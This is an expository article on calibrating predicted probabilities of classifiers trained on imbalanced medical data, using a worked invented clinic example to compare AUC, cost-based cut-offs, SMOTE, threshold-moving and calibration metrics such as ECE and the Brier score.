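# Calibrating the predicted probabilities of classifiers that favour frequent classes, and its importance for clinical decision support

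## What a predicted probability means and when it is calibrated

A classifier is a computer program that uses measured facts about a case, called features, to assign the case to a class. For example, a classifier might use a patient's age, blood tests and scan findings to estimate whether the patient has a disease. Developers build a classifier by fitting it to past cases whose class is already known. In medicine, most of those cases are usually patients without the disease, so one class is frequent (the majority class) and the other is rare (the minority class). Classifiers fitted to such data often put nearly every patient in the majority class and so miss almost all the patients who have the disease.

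Most classifiers produce a predicted probability as well as a label. This probability is the classifier's estimate of the chance that a case belongs to a class, given its features. Medical writers mostly call it predicted risk. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and the frequencies that doctors later observe. A classifier that always predicts the frequent class may have excellent or bad probabilities, and nobody can tell which from the labels alone.

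Predicted probabilities reach doctors and nurses through clinical decision support software, which gives them patient-specific estimates, alerts or advice. Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020), in *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, trace computer-based systems to the 1970s and distinguish those that use hand-written if-then rules from those that use machine learning or statistical pattern recognition. The FDA (2026), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the US, exempts some of this software from device regulation if, among other conditions, it informs a clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it.

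A label alone gives little information to a clinician who has to make the decision. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, point out that labelling treats everyone in a category as if they had the same risk. It also separates patients with nearly identical risks who fall on either side of the cut-off, the predicted probability at or above which the software classifies a patient as positive. With the probability, a doctor can order a scan at a risk that would not justify surgery, and a couple considering fertility treatment can apply their own standard. Wynants and colleagues accept that risk groups tied to a recommended action are more practical in emergency medicine, where there is little time to deliberate.

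### From features to a probability

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) describes how most machine-learning systems reach a decision in two stages. The classifier computes a score for each class, and a separate step then turns the scores into a decision. Logistic regression, a standard method for medical risk models, multiplies each feature by a weight fitted to past cases, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, which is the predicted probability. A neural network performs many layers of arithmetic before that last conversion. With two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so a 10% chance of disease means a 90% chance of no disease.

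Whatever the machinery, the target is the share of patients with these features who have the disease. Bayes' rule, an eighteenth-century theorem of probability, shows what that share depends on. Write D for the disease and x for the features:

P(D | x) = P(x | D) × P(D) / [P(x | D) × P(D) + P(x | not D) × P(not D)]

Here P(D) is the prevalence, the share of the population that has the disease. It is also the best estimate of a patient's risk before the doctor knows anything about them. P(x | D) is the chance of seeing these features in a patient who has the disease, and P(x | not D) is the chance of seeing them in a patient who does not. The rule combines the evidence from the features with the prevalence.

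The arithmetic gets much simpler in odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. In this form the long denominator cancels and Bayes' rule becomes

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is P(x | D) / P(x | not D), the number of times more often these features turn up in people with the disease than in people without it. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, works through the case of an 80-year-old man with a positive blood test for prostate cancer. The test is positive in 72% of men with the cancer and in 7% of men without it, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10.3. Habibzadeh assumes a prevalence of 80% at that age, or odds of 4. Multiplying gives odds of 41.2, a probability of 98%. Now carry a test of the same quality to a population in which 2% have the disease. The odds before are 1 to 49,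 the odds after are about 0.21, and a positive result means a probability of 17%.

Taking the natural logarithm of the odds gives the log-odds, or logit: ln(p/(1 − p)). Multiplication turns into addition:

log-odds after = log-odds before + ln(likelihood ratio)

A logistic regression adds up its terms to give the log-odds of the event. The log-odds form also gives prevalence its own term, so if a disease becomes more common while the likelihood ratios stay the same, every patient's log-odds rise by the same amount. But constant likelihood ratios are an idealisation. Habibzadeh cites a review covering 416 studies in which higher prevalence was associated with lower specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative), so in hospitals the evidence and prevalence are not fully separate.

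### A clinic of 10,000 patients

As an example, an invented clinic has 10,000 patients, of whom 200 have a certain disease, a prevalence of 2%. A model sorts the patients into three groups and predicts the same risk for everyone in a group.

| Predicted risk | Patients | With the disease | Without the disease | Likelihood ratio | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9,000 | 45 | 8,955 | 0.25 | −5.29 |
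| 10% | 800 | 80 | 720 | 5.44 | −2.20 |
| 37.5% | 200 | 75 | 125 | 29.4 | −0.51 |
| All patients | 10,000 | 200 | 9,800 | – | −3.89 (at 2%) |

Bayes' rule reproduces each row. The group at 10% contains 40% of the patients with the disease (80 of 200) and 7.35% of those without it (720 of 9,800), a ratio of 5.44. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 49 by 5.44 gives odds of 1 to 9, which is a risk of 10%. For the 9,000 patients at the bottom, the odds fall to a quarter of their starting value.

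### What calibration requires

A model is calibrated if, for every probability p that it gives out,

P(event | predicted probability = p) = p

A model is calibrated when, among the cases it gives a probability p, a fraction p have the event. The clinic's model meets this condition, since 45 of 9,000 is 0.5%, 80 of 800 is 10% and 75 of 200 is 37.5%.

Calibration is conditional on the model's output, not on the patient's features. Ferrer and Ramos (2024) stress this in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* because it means that a model that ignores the features and gives everyone the prevalence is perfectly calibrated. In the clinic, such a model would give all 10,000 patients a risk of 2%, and 2% of them do have the disease, but it would not help a doctor decide whom to examine first.

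Some researchers define calibration more loosely than this, and others more strictly. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe four levels. Mean calibration requires only that the average prediction match the overall event rate, so a model can achieve it while overestimating risk for half the patients and underestimating it for the rest. Weak calibration also requires that predictions not be, on the whole, too extreme or too close to the average, and statisticians check it with the calibration intercept and slope. The definition above is moderate calibration. Strong calibration requires the right risk for every combination of features, which Van Calster and colleagues regard as utopian. *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (2023) reports the same hierarchy and notes that its proposers think moderate calibration should be the final test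 of a risk model.

### Ranking well with the wrong numbers

Discrimination is the ability to rank cases with the event above cases without it. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen case without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

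In the clinic there are 200 × 9,800 = 1,960,000 ways to pair a patient who has the disease with one who does not. The model ranks the sick patient higher in 1,442,025 pairs and lower in 48,025. In the remaining 469,950, both patients are in the same group, and each tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore (1,442,025 + 234,975) / 1,960,000, or 0.86. The model that gives everyone 2% produces only ties, so its AUC is 0.5.

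The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, not their size. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant and that had an AUC of 0.91 in their data. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 leaves the AUC at 0.91, but decisions based on the new values would steer even women at extremely high risk away from the surgery they need. In the clinic, the same division would leave the AUC at 0.86, but the predictions would imply 2 cases among 10,000 patients instead of 200. Even a model that ranks patients perfectly can be miscalibrated. If it gives 3% to each of the 200 patients with the disease and 1% to everyone else, its AUC is 1, yet every patient with a "3% risk" is ill.

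Published models show the same gap in milder form. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a comparison of two models for predicting the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease in 2 million British patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better than QRISK2-2011, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk. At the traditional cut-off of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, against 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2-2011. Choosing between the models on AUC would therefore have nearly doubled the number of men selected for intervention. Researchers often have little besides AUC to go on. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, notes that appraisals of machine-learning models across medicine have repeatedly found calibration to be the performance measure that studies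 most often omit.

Accuracy is a different measure, the share of cases given the correct label. It can be computed only after someone has picked a cut-off, and it counts every case equally. Ferrer notes that this makes it rather insensitive to how a model does on rare classes. If 200 of 10,000 patients have a disease, a program that labels everyone "healthy" is 98% accurate but misses all 200. Accuracy is also the same whether a patient's predicted risk is 1% or 40%, if both fall below the cut-off.

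Researchers disagree about how much calibration should count on its own. Ferrer and Ramos argue that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for probabilities to be useful, since a somewhat miscalibrated model with strong discrimination can support far better decisions than one that always predicts the prevalence. They would use calibration measures during development, to diagnose faults that can be corrected later, and compare finished models on scores that reflect both calibration and discrimination. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, writing about medicine, hold that poor calibration can make a model clinically useless or even harmful. These positions are closer than they seem, because they apply to different stages of a model's use. A developer can often rescale a miscalibrated model that ranks patients well, but rescaling cannot help a model that predicts 2% for everyone. A doctor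 using the finished model cannot rescale it, so if it shows 20% for patients of whom 10% have the disease, those patients will be told twice their actual risk.

### A risk describes a group

According to Wynants and colleagues, a predicted cancer risk of 30% means that one would expect to find 30 malignancies among 100 women with that prediction. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) describes risk as the probability of the event among people with the same predictor values. Two patients with identical values can have different outcomes, and this does not invalidate the prediction.

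One patient's outcome cannot show whether the clinic's 10% prediction was right, because 80 of the 800 patients in that group have the disease and the rest do not. A single outcome can refute only a prediction of exactly 0% or 100%. If 160 of the 800 had been ill, though, the 10% would be wrong, because random variation is typically about 8 or 9 patients either side of 80 and could not plausibly explain the difference. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) makes the general point that nobody can measure an individual's probability, but the average over a large enough group is measurable, and a mismatch there proves the model wrong.

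Every patient belongs to many groups, so a patient can have more than one correct risk. Suppose that 400 of the clinic's 800 patients at 10% smoke, and that 60 of the smokers and 20 of the non-smokers have the disease. A model that ignores smoking gives all 800 a risk of 10%, while one that includes it gives smokers 15% and non-smokers 5%. Both models are calibrated, but they give each smoker a different risk. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) argues from it that people may not have a single true risk, and that disagreement between valid models is therefore more than statistical noise. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, reviews the main interpretations of probability and concludes that individual risk is still a highly problematic idea, but that people who know the pitfalls can put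 it to practical use.

Models can disagree widely about the same patient's risk. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models to predict ovarian cancer, varying the modelling method, the way of measuring the predictors, the hospital that supplied the data and the random sample, and applied them all to the same 100 patients. Even with 10,000 training patients per model, the estimates for a single patient spanned 39 percentage points on average, after excluding the most extreme 5%. The average AUC stayed between 0.92 and 0.93. With a cut-off of 10%, about 11% of the models would have recommended something different for a given patient than the majority did. The spread would probably be narrower in the clinic, where malignancy is rarer than the 37% in the study's data, because rarer events produce smaller ranges, as Barreñada and colleagues note. Even a smaller range can include estimates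 on both sides of a cut-off. They advise telling patients about the uncertainty but see no reason to drop the models, since a model can improve decisions across a population even if it can't estimate any one person's risk precisely.

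## Why a rare class is seldom predicted even when its probabilities are right

Software usually labels each case with its most probable class, which means a cut-off of 50% when there are two classes. In the clinic of 10,000 patients, the model's highest predicted risk is 37.5%, so this rule labels every patient healthy. The labels are 98% accurate, but their sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the classifier flags, is 0. The probabilities are still right, because the model is calibrated.

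By Bayes' rule, a patient's risk of a rare illness exceeds 50% only when the evidence is very strong. At a prevalence of 2% the starting odds are 1 to 49, so the patient's features must be more than 49 times as common among the ill as among the healthy before illness becomes the more probable class. The strongest evidence in the clinic has a likelihood ratio of 29.4, which is too low to meet that threshold but would mean a risk of 97% if half the population were ill.

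The effect appears in fitted models too. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to simulated training sets of 2,500 or 5,000 patients and tested each model on 100,000 new cases. When 1% of patients had the event, a 50% cut-off gave a median sensitivity of 0% and a median specificity of 100%. The predicted probabilities were still right on average, as the median calibration intercept, which is 0 when they are neither too high nor too low overall, stayed between −0.05 and 0.03.

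### Why accuracy favours the frequent class

Flagging a patient whose risk is p is correct with probability p, whereas labelling the same patient "healthy" is correct with probability 1 − p, so flagging raises the expected accuracy only if p is above 50%. In the clinic, flagging the 200 patients at highest risk would correct 75 labels but make 125 correct ones wrong, and accuracy would fall from 98% to 97.5%. A developer who chose the clinic's cut-off by accuracy would flag no one.

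In a well-known case from around 2000, Nitesh Chawla, then a graduate student, was trying to detect cancerous pixels in mammograms, using data with 10,923 examples of the frequent class and 260 of the rare one. Fernández, García and colleagues (2018) recall in *SMOTE for Learning from Imbalanced Data*, a retrospective that Chawla co-wrote, that a decision tree reached an accuracy of about 97%. Chawla was delighted until it turned out that guessing the frequent class every time would have scored 97.68%. The tree also did poorly on the rare class, which it was built to detect.

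The episode led to SMOTE, a method that adds artificial rare-class cases to the training data. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues introduced it in *SMOTE* (2002), where they already rejected accuracy as a measure when one class is rare or some errors are worse than others, and compared methods by AUC instead.

Accuracy can mislead even when neither class is rare. In *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* (2017), the biostatistician Frank Harrell simulated 400 people, 57% of whom had an event that depended strongly on age and sex. The AUC and a standard likelihood test both showed that age and sex mattered, but the most accurate model left out sex. Harrell explains that accuracy jumps whenever a prediction crosses the cut-off, however small the change, so it can favour a model with the wrong features and weights.

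Many researchers still use accuracy. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* reviews papers from three major machine-learning conferences, one of them on health, and finds that the papers rely mainly on accuracy and AUC.

### Setting the cut-off from the costs of errors

Accuracy counts a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad. Few clinicians would agree, and Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows what to do when the costs differ. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive (flagging a healthy patient) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (missing an ill one), and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. For a patient with risk p, flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the flag is a mistake only if the patient is healthy. Not flagging has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is the better choice when

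(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

and solving for p gives the cut-off:

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, the cut-off is 1/2, the usual rule. If the clinic's doctors judge a missed case to be 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. The table counts a false alarm as 1 unit of harm and a missed case as 19.

| Patients flagged | Ill patients found | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Total cost |
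|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cut-off 50%) | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 98.0% | 3,800 |
| The 200 at 37.5% | 75 | 125 | 37.5% | 98.7% | 97.5% | 2,500 |
| The 1,000 at 10% or more (cut-off 5%) | 155 | 845 | 77.5% | 91.4% | 91.1% | 1,700 |
| All 10,000 | 200 | 9,800 | 100% | 0% | 2.0% | 9,800 |

The 5% cut-off does the least total harm if a missed case is as bad as 19 false alarms, although its accuracy is about 7 points lower than that of flagging nobody. Flagging the patients at 10% risk produces 9 false alarms for each case found, which is worthwhile at that ratio, but flagging those at 0.5% produces 199, which is too many. Net benefit, a measure of how useful a model is for decisions, uses the same ratio to weigh false alarms against cases found.

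Elkan's costs can include wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money. Correct decisions can have costs too, since an ill patient also has the follow-up scan. In that case, C_FP is the extra cost of flagging a healthy patient compared with leaving them alone, and C_FN is the extra cost of missing an ill patient compared with treating them. The rule can also recommend acting on the less probable class. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

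All this depends on the probabilities being right. If the clinic's model gave the bottom group 6% instead of 0.5%, a 5% cut-off would flag all 10,000 patients.

### Is the imbalance itself a problem?

Much of the research on imbalanced data starts from the missing rare-class predictions and treats the unequal class sizes as a defect to correct. The usual correction is rebalancing, which means changing the class proportions in the training data. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues quote a 2009 review by He and Garcia, who found accuracies close to 100% on the frequent class and of 0 to 10% on the rare one. Fernández and colleagues likewise trace the field to researchers' surprise that standard algorithms did so much better on the frequent class. Researchers have never agreed on how unequal classes must be to count as imbalanced. *Foundations of Imbalanced Learning* (2012) points out that virtually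 no dataset is perfectly balanced, so "unequal" alone is not a useful definition.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues reply that imbalance is not a problem in itself. In their simulations, lowering the cut-off to the event rate balanced sensitivity and specificity much as rebalancing the data did. Harrell objects more broadly in *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), where he finds it odd that researchers respond to a rare disease by throwing away good data on healthy people. On this view, predicting a label is itself the mistake, because a label fixes the costs of errors before the doctor has seen the patient.

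Harrell accepts labels for tasks such as reading printed characters, where the input nearly determines the answer. Even a rare letter can get a probability near 100%, so a 50% cut-off does little harm there, but disease is seldom that predictable.

The critics are right about the clinic, because its model already has the correct probabilities and no change to the training data could improve the labels by more than a lower cut-off does. Like the critics, Chawla and colleagues rejected accuracy as a measure of performance. The two sides still disagree about whether rebalancing helps a model to rank patients better. A new cut-off cannot do that, since it only divides the same ranking at a different point. Chawla and colleagues reported better rankings when they combined SMOTE with undersampling (discarding some frequent-class cases). Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found no gain in AUC from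 any form of rebalancing, though they tested only logistic regression.

More recent evidence suggests that the answer depends on the model. Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, ran four kinds of model on 45 tasks, 30 of them synthetic, and measured F1. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The table shows the average gain in F1 over the same model without SMOTE at a 50% cut-off.

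| Model | Tuned cut-off | SMOTE and tuned cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | +0.035 | +0.170 |
| Random forest | +0.101 | +0.092 |
| Gradient boosting | +0.057 | +0.036 |
| Logistic regression | +0.044 | +0.005 |
| All four | +0.059 | +0.076 |

SMOTE did better overall only because of the small neural network. For the other three kinds of model, including the logistic regression common in medicine, tuning the cut-off alone did better. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) surveyed the literature in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* and reached a similar view. Papers that propose a new method report beating SMOTE in 79% of decided comparisons, but independent studies find that the gains shrink with strong models and tuned cut-offs. Intharah and colleagues conclude that, for data in tables, a new variant of SMOTE should no longer count as a contribution in itself.

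As imbalanced-learning researchers argue, a rare class can be hard to learn. With 2,500 patients and an event rate of 1%, a model has about 25 events to learn from, whatever the cut-off. Intharah and colleagues list further difficulties that the class ratio does not capture, such as noisy examples and classes whose features overlap. Some algorithms also discard what little evidence there is. Elkan describes how C4.5, a standard method for building decision trees, often prunes a tree down to a single node when all classes but one are rare. That tree predicts the frequent class for everyone and gives everyone the same probability, so no cut-off can separate the patients. Elkan recommends not pruning when the tree has to supply probabilities, and smoothing the estimates at its end nodes, where there may be only a handful of cases.

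### Moving the cut-off and keeping the natural class proportions

Elkan generally advises training on the data as they are and then applying the cut-off to the probabilities, which researchers call threshold-moving. The idea is older than SMOTE. Chawla and colleagues cite a 1994 paper by Lewis and Catlett that built a cut-off based on the ratio of losses into C4.5.

Collell, Prelec and Patil (2016), in *Reviving Threshold-Moving*, combine the idea with bagging, which means training many models on random resamples of the data and averaging their predictions. Researchers who use bagging on data with a rare class usually balance each resample, but Collell and colleagues draw cases at random with replacement, so the classes keep roughly their natural proportions. They then divide each class's average probability by a threshold for that class and choose the class with the highest result. If the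 frequent class makes up 80% of the data and a case has a 70% probability of belonging to it, the scores are 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 for the frequent class and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for the rare one, so the method picks the rare class.

In that example the thresholds are the class shares, which for two classes means a cut-off at the prevalence. Collell and colleagues prove that this choice maximises the average of sensitivity and specificity (macro accuracy, or balanced accuracy) if the probabilities are right and prevalence is the same in use as in training. If the prevalence is π, flagging a patient with risk p increases sensitivity in proportion to p/π and reduces specificity in proportion to (1 − p)/(1 − π). The gain exceeds the loss exactly when p is above π.

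In the clinic, a 2% cut-off flags the same 1,000 patients as a 5% cut-off, because no group falls between the two, and balanced accuracy rises from 50% to 84.4%. But by Elkan's formula, setting the cut-off at the 2% prevalence is right only if a missed case is 49 times as bad as a false alarm. If the prevalence were 20%, the same rule would imply a ratio of 4. A missed cancer harms a patient just as much when the cancer is common, so the prevalence is a poor substitute for a judgement about how harmful each error is.

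F1 has a similar weakness. In the clinic, flagging the top 200 patients gives an F1 of 0.375, and flagging 1,000 gives 0.258. A developer who tunes the cut-off for F1 would choose the smaller group and miss 125 of the 200 ill patients. The total cost would be 2,500, compared with 1,700 for flagging 1,000 patients. The threshold that Collell and colleagues propose for F1, halfway between the prevalence and 50%, is 26% here and leads to the same choice.

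One advantage of threshold-moving over rebalancing is that the developer can change the cut-off without retraining, instead of having to commit to an objective before training starts. *A simple plug-in bagging ensemble based on threshold-moving* (2018), the journal version of the method, reports results close to the best any cut-off could achieve, with both decision trees and neural networks.

Threshold-moving also works for TabPFN-2.5, a much newer kind of model. This neural network is pretrained on synthetic tables and classifies new cases from a set of labelled examples without further training. McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026), in *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, tested it on 11 datasets, with 5% to 30% of the labelled examples from the rare class. Moving the cut-off from 50% to the rare class's share of the examples raised balanced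 accuracy from 0.710 to 0.793. Discarding frequent-class examples until the classes were equal raised it to 0.779, and duplicating rare ones lowered it to 0.621. They also describe the model's probabilities as biased towards the frequent class. But half of their test cases came from the rare class, so even probabilities that were right for the proportions in the labelled examples would look too low for that class.

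Developers can also choose the cut-off from data. The Python library scikit-learn includes a tool that does this using costs supplied by the user. This cut-off is an estimate, so it has some error. Musayev found that tuning raised F1 most, by 0.120, when there were 15 to 40 frequent-class cases for each rare one. Beyond 100 to 1, the gain fell to 0.045, plausibly because there were too few rare cases to locate the best cut-off reliably. Elkan's formula avoids this problem because it needs only the costs.

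Musayev also checked whether badly calibrated models gained the most from tuning. If they had, developers could have tuned only when calibration was poor. Across 540 runs, the correlation between calibration error and the gain in F1 was −0.087, too weak to be useful. The clinic example makes this less surprising, because even a perfectly calibrated model there finds none of the ill patients at a cut-off of 50% but 155 of them at 5%.

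## Measuring calibration when one class is rare

A cut-off based on how serious each kind of error is leads to good decisions only if the probabilities are right, so developers have to check them. This is difficult with a rare disease, because most patients have a very low risk and a serious miscalibration may affect only a few of them. Suppose a fault makes the clinic's software show a risk of 18% for the 200 patients at highest risk, although 37.5% of them have the disease, while it still shows the correct risk for everyone else. The order of the patients has not changed, so the AUC is still 0.86. But the software now predicts 161 cases instead of 200, and a doctor who refers patients to a specialist at a risk of 25% would refer nobody. The usual measures of calibration differ greatly in how clearly they reveal this fault.

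### The calibration curve

To draw a binned calibration curve, an analyst sorts the patients by predicted risk and divides them into groups called bins. For each bin, the analyst plots the average predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the share of patients who had the event on the vertical axis. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from random variation. Points above the diagonal mean the predictions are too low, and points below it mean they are too high.

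Equal-width bins cover equal ranges of predicted risk, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. When a disease is rare, nearly all patients fall in the first bin, which contains 9,000 of the clinic's 10,000 patients. Equal-count bins contain equal numbers of patients. If the analyst divides the clinic's patients into ten such bins, nine contain only patients with a predicted risk of 0.5%.

Neither method reveals the fault, because both put the 800 patients shown 10% and the 200 shown 18% in the same bin. Together these patients make up both the 10–20% range and the top tenth. The average prediction in that bin is 11.6% and the observed share is 15.5%. On the curve this looks like a modest underestimate for all 1,000 patients, although the predictions for 800 of them are exactly right and those for the other 200 are less than half of what they should be. Narrower bins at the top would separate the two groups,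 but each bin would contain fewer cases and its point would be less reliable.

Smoothed curves do not need fixed bins. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues used loess, which estimates the event rate at each predicted risk from patients with similar predictions, giving the most weight to the closest. The analyst still has to choose how wide a range of predictions counts as similar.

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) recommends isotonic regression, which assumes only that the true event rate never falls as the predicted risk rises. The algorithm starts with the observed rate at each predicted value and merges neighbours wherever the rate drops. Suppose three groups of 100 patients have predicted risks of 5%, 6% and 7%, and 4, 8 and 6 patients respectively have the event. The rate drops from 8% to 6%, so the algorithm pools the last two groups and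 assigns both a rate of 7%. The data determine the bins, so the analyst has nothing to tune. In the faulty clinic the observed rates rise from 0.5% to 10% to 37.5%, so the algorithm would keep the three groups separate and the curve would show the 18% prediction against a true rate of 37.5%.

### The calibration intercept and slope

Two logistic regressions condense the curve into two numbers. Both use the observed outcomes and LP, the log-odds of the predicted probability. The first is

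log-odds of the event = a + LP

The analyst fixes the coefficient of LP at 1 and estimates only a, the calibration intercept. If a is below 0, the predictions are too high on average, and if it is above 0 they are too low. The second regression also estimates the coefficient:

log-odds of the event = a′ + b × LP

Here b is the calibration slope. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are too close to the average. The a′ in this regression is not the calibration intercept, because its value depends on b.

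For the faulty clinic, a is 0.24 and b is 1.15. These values correctly show that the predictions are too low on average and not spread out enough, but they understate the fault. An intercept of 0.24 means that the odds are too low by a factor of about 1.3, but for the top 200 patients the factor is 2.7. The table shows the risks that each fitted regression implies.

| | 9,000 patients | 800 patients | 200 patients | Level of calibration reached |
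|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty software | 0.5% | 10% | 18% | None |
| First regression (a only) | 0.6% | 12.4% | 21.8% | Mean |
| Second regression (a′ and b) | 0.4% | 13.6% | 25.7% | Weak |
| Observed share with the disease | 0.5% | 10% | 37.5% | Moderate |

The last column uses the four levels of calibration described earlier, from *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016). After the first regression the model predicts the right total of 200 cases, which is mean calibration. After the second it also has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, which is weak calibration. But a straight line on the log-odds scale cannot correct an error in one part of the range, so the 200 patients at highest risk would still be given a risk of 25.7% instead of 37.5%, and the 800 patients whose predictions were right to begin with would be given a risk that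 is too high.

Van Calster and colleagues prove that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model are non-harmful, meaning they are never worse than treating everyone or treating no one. Weak calibration does not guarantee this. They also warn that pursuing strong calibration encourages needlessly complicated models.

The calibration slope and intercept have to be read together. *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure*, a Vietnamese study from October 2026, reports a slope of 1.09 for its random forest, which is close to the ideal of 1. But all its models had intercepts between −1.00 and −1.91, so they greatly overestimated the risk of death.

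### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning researchers often prefer a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between prediction and observation across the bins, weighted by the number of patients in each:

ECE = sum over bins of (patients in bin / all patients) × |average prediction − observed share|

In the faulty clinic, the only gap is 19.5 percentage points and affects 2% of the patients, so the ECE is 0.02 × 19.5, or 0.39 percentage points. A reader who sees an ECE of 0.4 points would hardly guess that the software understates the risk of the sickest group by half. The ECE weights each gap by the share of patients it affects, so when few patients have a high risk, an error among them barely changes the average.

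Binning can hide errors completely. Suppose the software also showed 14.9% to the 800 patients whose risk is 10%. The 10–20% bin would then contain one group whose predicted risk is too high and another whose predicted risk is too low, and the errors would cancel. The bin's average prediction would equal the observed share, 15.5%, and the ECE would be practically zero even though 1,000 patients had been given the wrong risk. A model that gives everyone 2% also has an ECE of exactly zero.

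Small samples, by contrast, inflate ECE. The observed share in a bin differs from the true risk by chance, and because ECE ignores the sign of each gap, these differences add up instead of cancelling. If an analyst tested the clinic's *correct* model on random samples of 1,000 patients, with one bin for each risk group, the ECE would average about 0.56 points, more than the 0.39 points that the fault produces in the whole clinic. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) found only two measures that stayed consistent as the amount of data changed: the square root of the Brier score and one based on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. An ECE for a rare disease is therefore of little use without the number of events and the gap in the highest-risk group.

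### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event and 0 for no event. Lower is better. For one patient with a true risk q and a predicted risk p, the expected score is

p² − 2pq + q = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

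The first part, q(1 − q), comes from the unpredictability of the outcome, and no model can remove it. The second part is the penalty for a wrong prediction. It is lowest when p equals q, so statisticians call the Brier score a proper score.

For a whole group of patients, the score splits into three components, which Dimitriadis and colleagues estimate with isotonic regression:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

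Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the observed rate at that prediction. Discrimination is the average squared distance of those observed rates from the prevalence, so it is larger when the model better separates high-risk from low-risk patients. Uncertainty is prevalence × (1 − prevalence), which is 0.0196 in the clinic for every model.

| Model | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | ECE (percentage points) |
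|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model | 0.0164 | 0 | 0.0032 | 0 |
| Top 200 shown 18% | 0.0171 | 0.0008 | 0.0032 | 0.39 |
| 2% for everyone | 0.0196 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0% for everyone | 0.0200 | 0.0004 | 0 | 2.0 |

A model that gives every patient a risk of 0% has a Brier score of 0.0200, which looks excellent on a scale from 0 to 1. The calibrated model scores 0.0164, so a useful model improves on no model at all by only 0.0036. The two calibration measures also rank the miscalibrated models differently. ECE is five times as high for the model that gives everyone 0%, while the miscalibration component is higher for the model that is wrong only about the top 200, because squaring gives large gaps more weight.

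These differences are small partly because the Brier score covers every possible cut-off. Dimitriadis and colleagues describe the Murphy curve, which plots the average loss from errors at each cut-off from 0 to 100%, and note that the area under it equals the Brier score. In the clinic, no model in the table flags anyone at cut-offs above 37.5%. That part of the range contributes 0.0078 to every model's score, almost half of the calibrated model's total. Yet no doctor there would use such a high cut-off for a disease where a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Net benefit avoids this problem by evaluating decisions at the cut-off doctors would use.

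The logarithmic score, another proper score, penalises false certainty much more heavily. The penalty is −ln(p) when the event occurs, so a single ill patient with a predicted risk of 0% makes the average infinite, as happens with the model that gives everyone 0%. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that some statisticians find such a penalty unacceptable, since one patient can outweigh all the others.

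A low Brier score does not prove good calibration, though researchers often read it that way. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* describes the Brier score as a calibration metric on which lower scores mean a well-calibrated model. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, lists this interpretation as one of five common mistakes. In the clinic example, the model with a faulty top group has a lower Brier score than the perfectly calibrated model that gives everyone 2%.

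A model with exactly the right risks has a Brier score above 0 unless every risk is 0% or 100%, so some people are wrong to expect a perfect model to score 0. Others wrongly think that a score close to prevalence × (1 − prevalence) shows a model to be useless. If all patients have similar risks, the best possible model will score close to that value. Reasonable predictions can even score above it, because chance alone can raise the score in a small sample. It is also a mistake to assume that the model with the lower score is always better.

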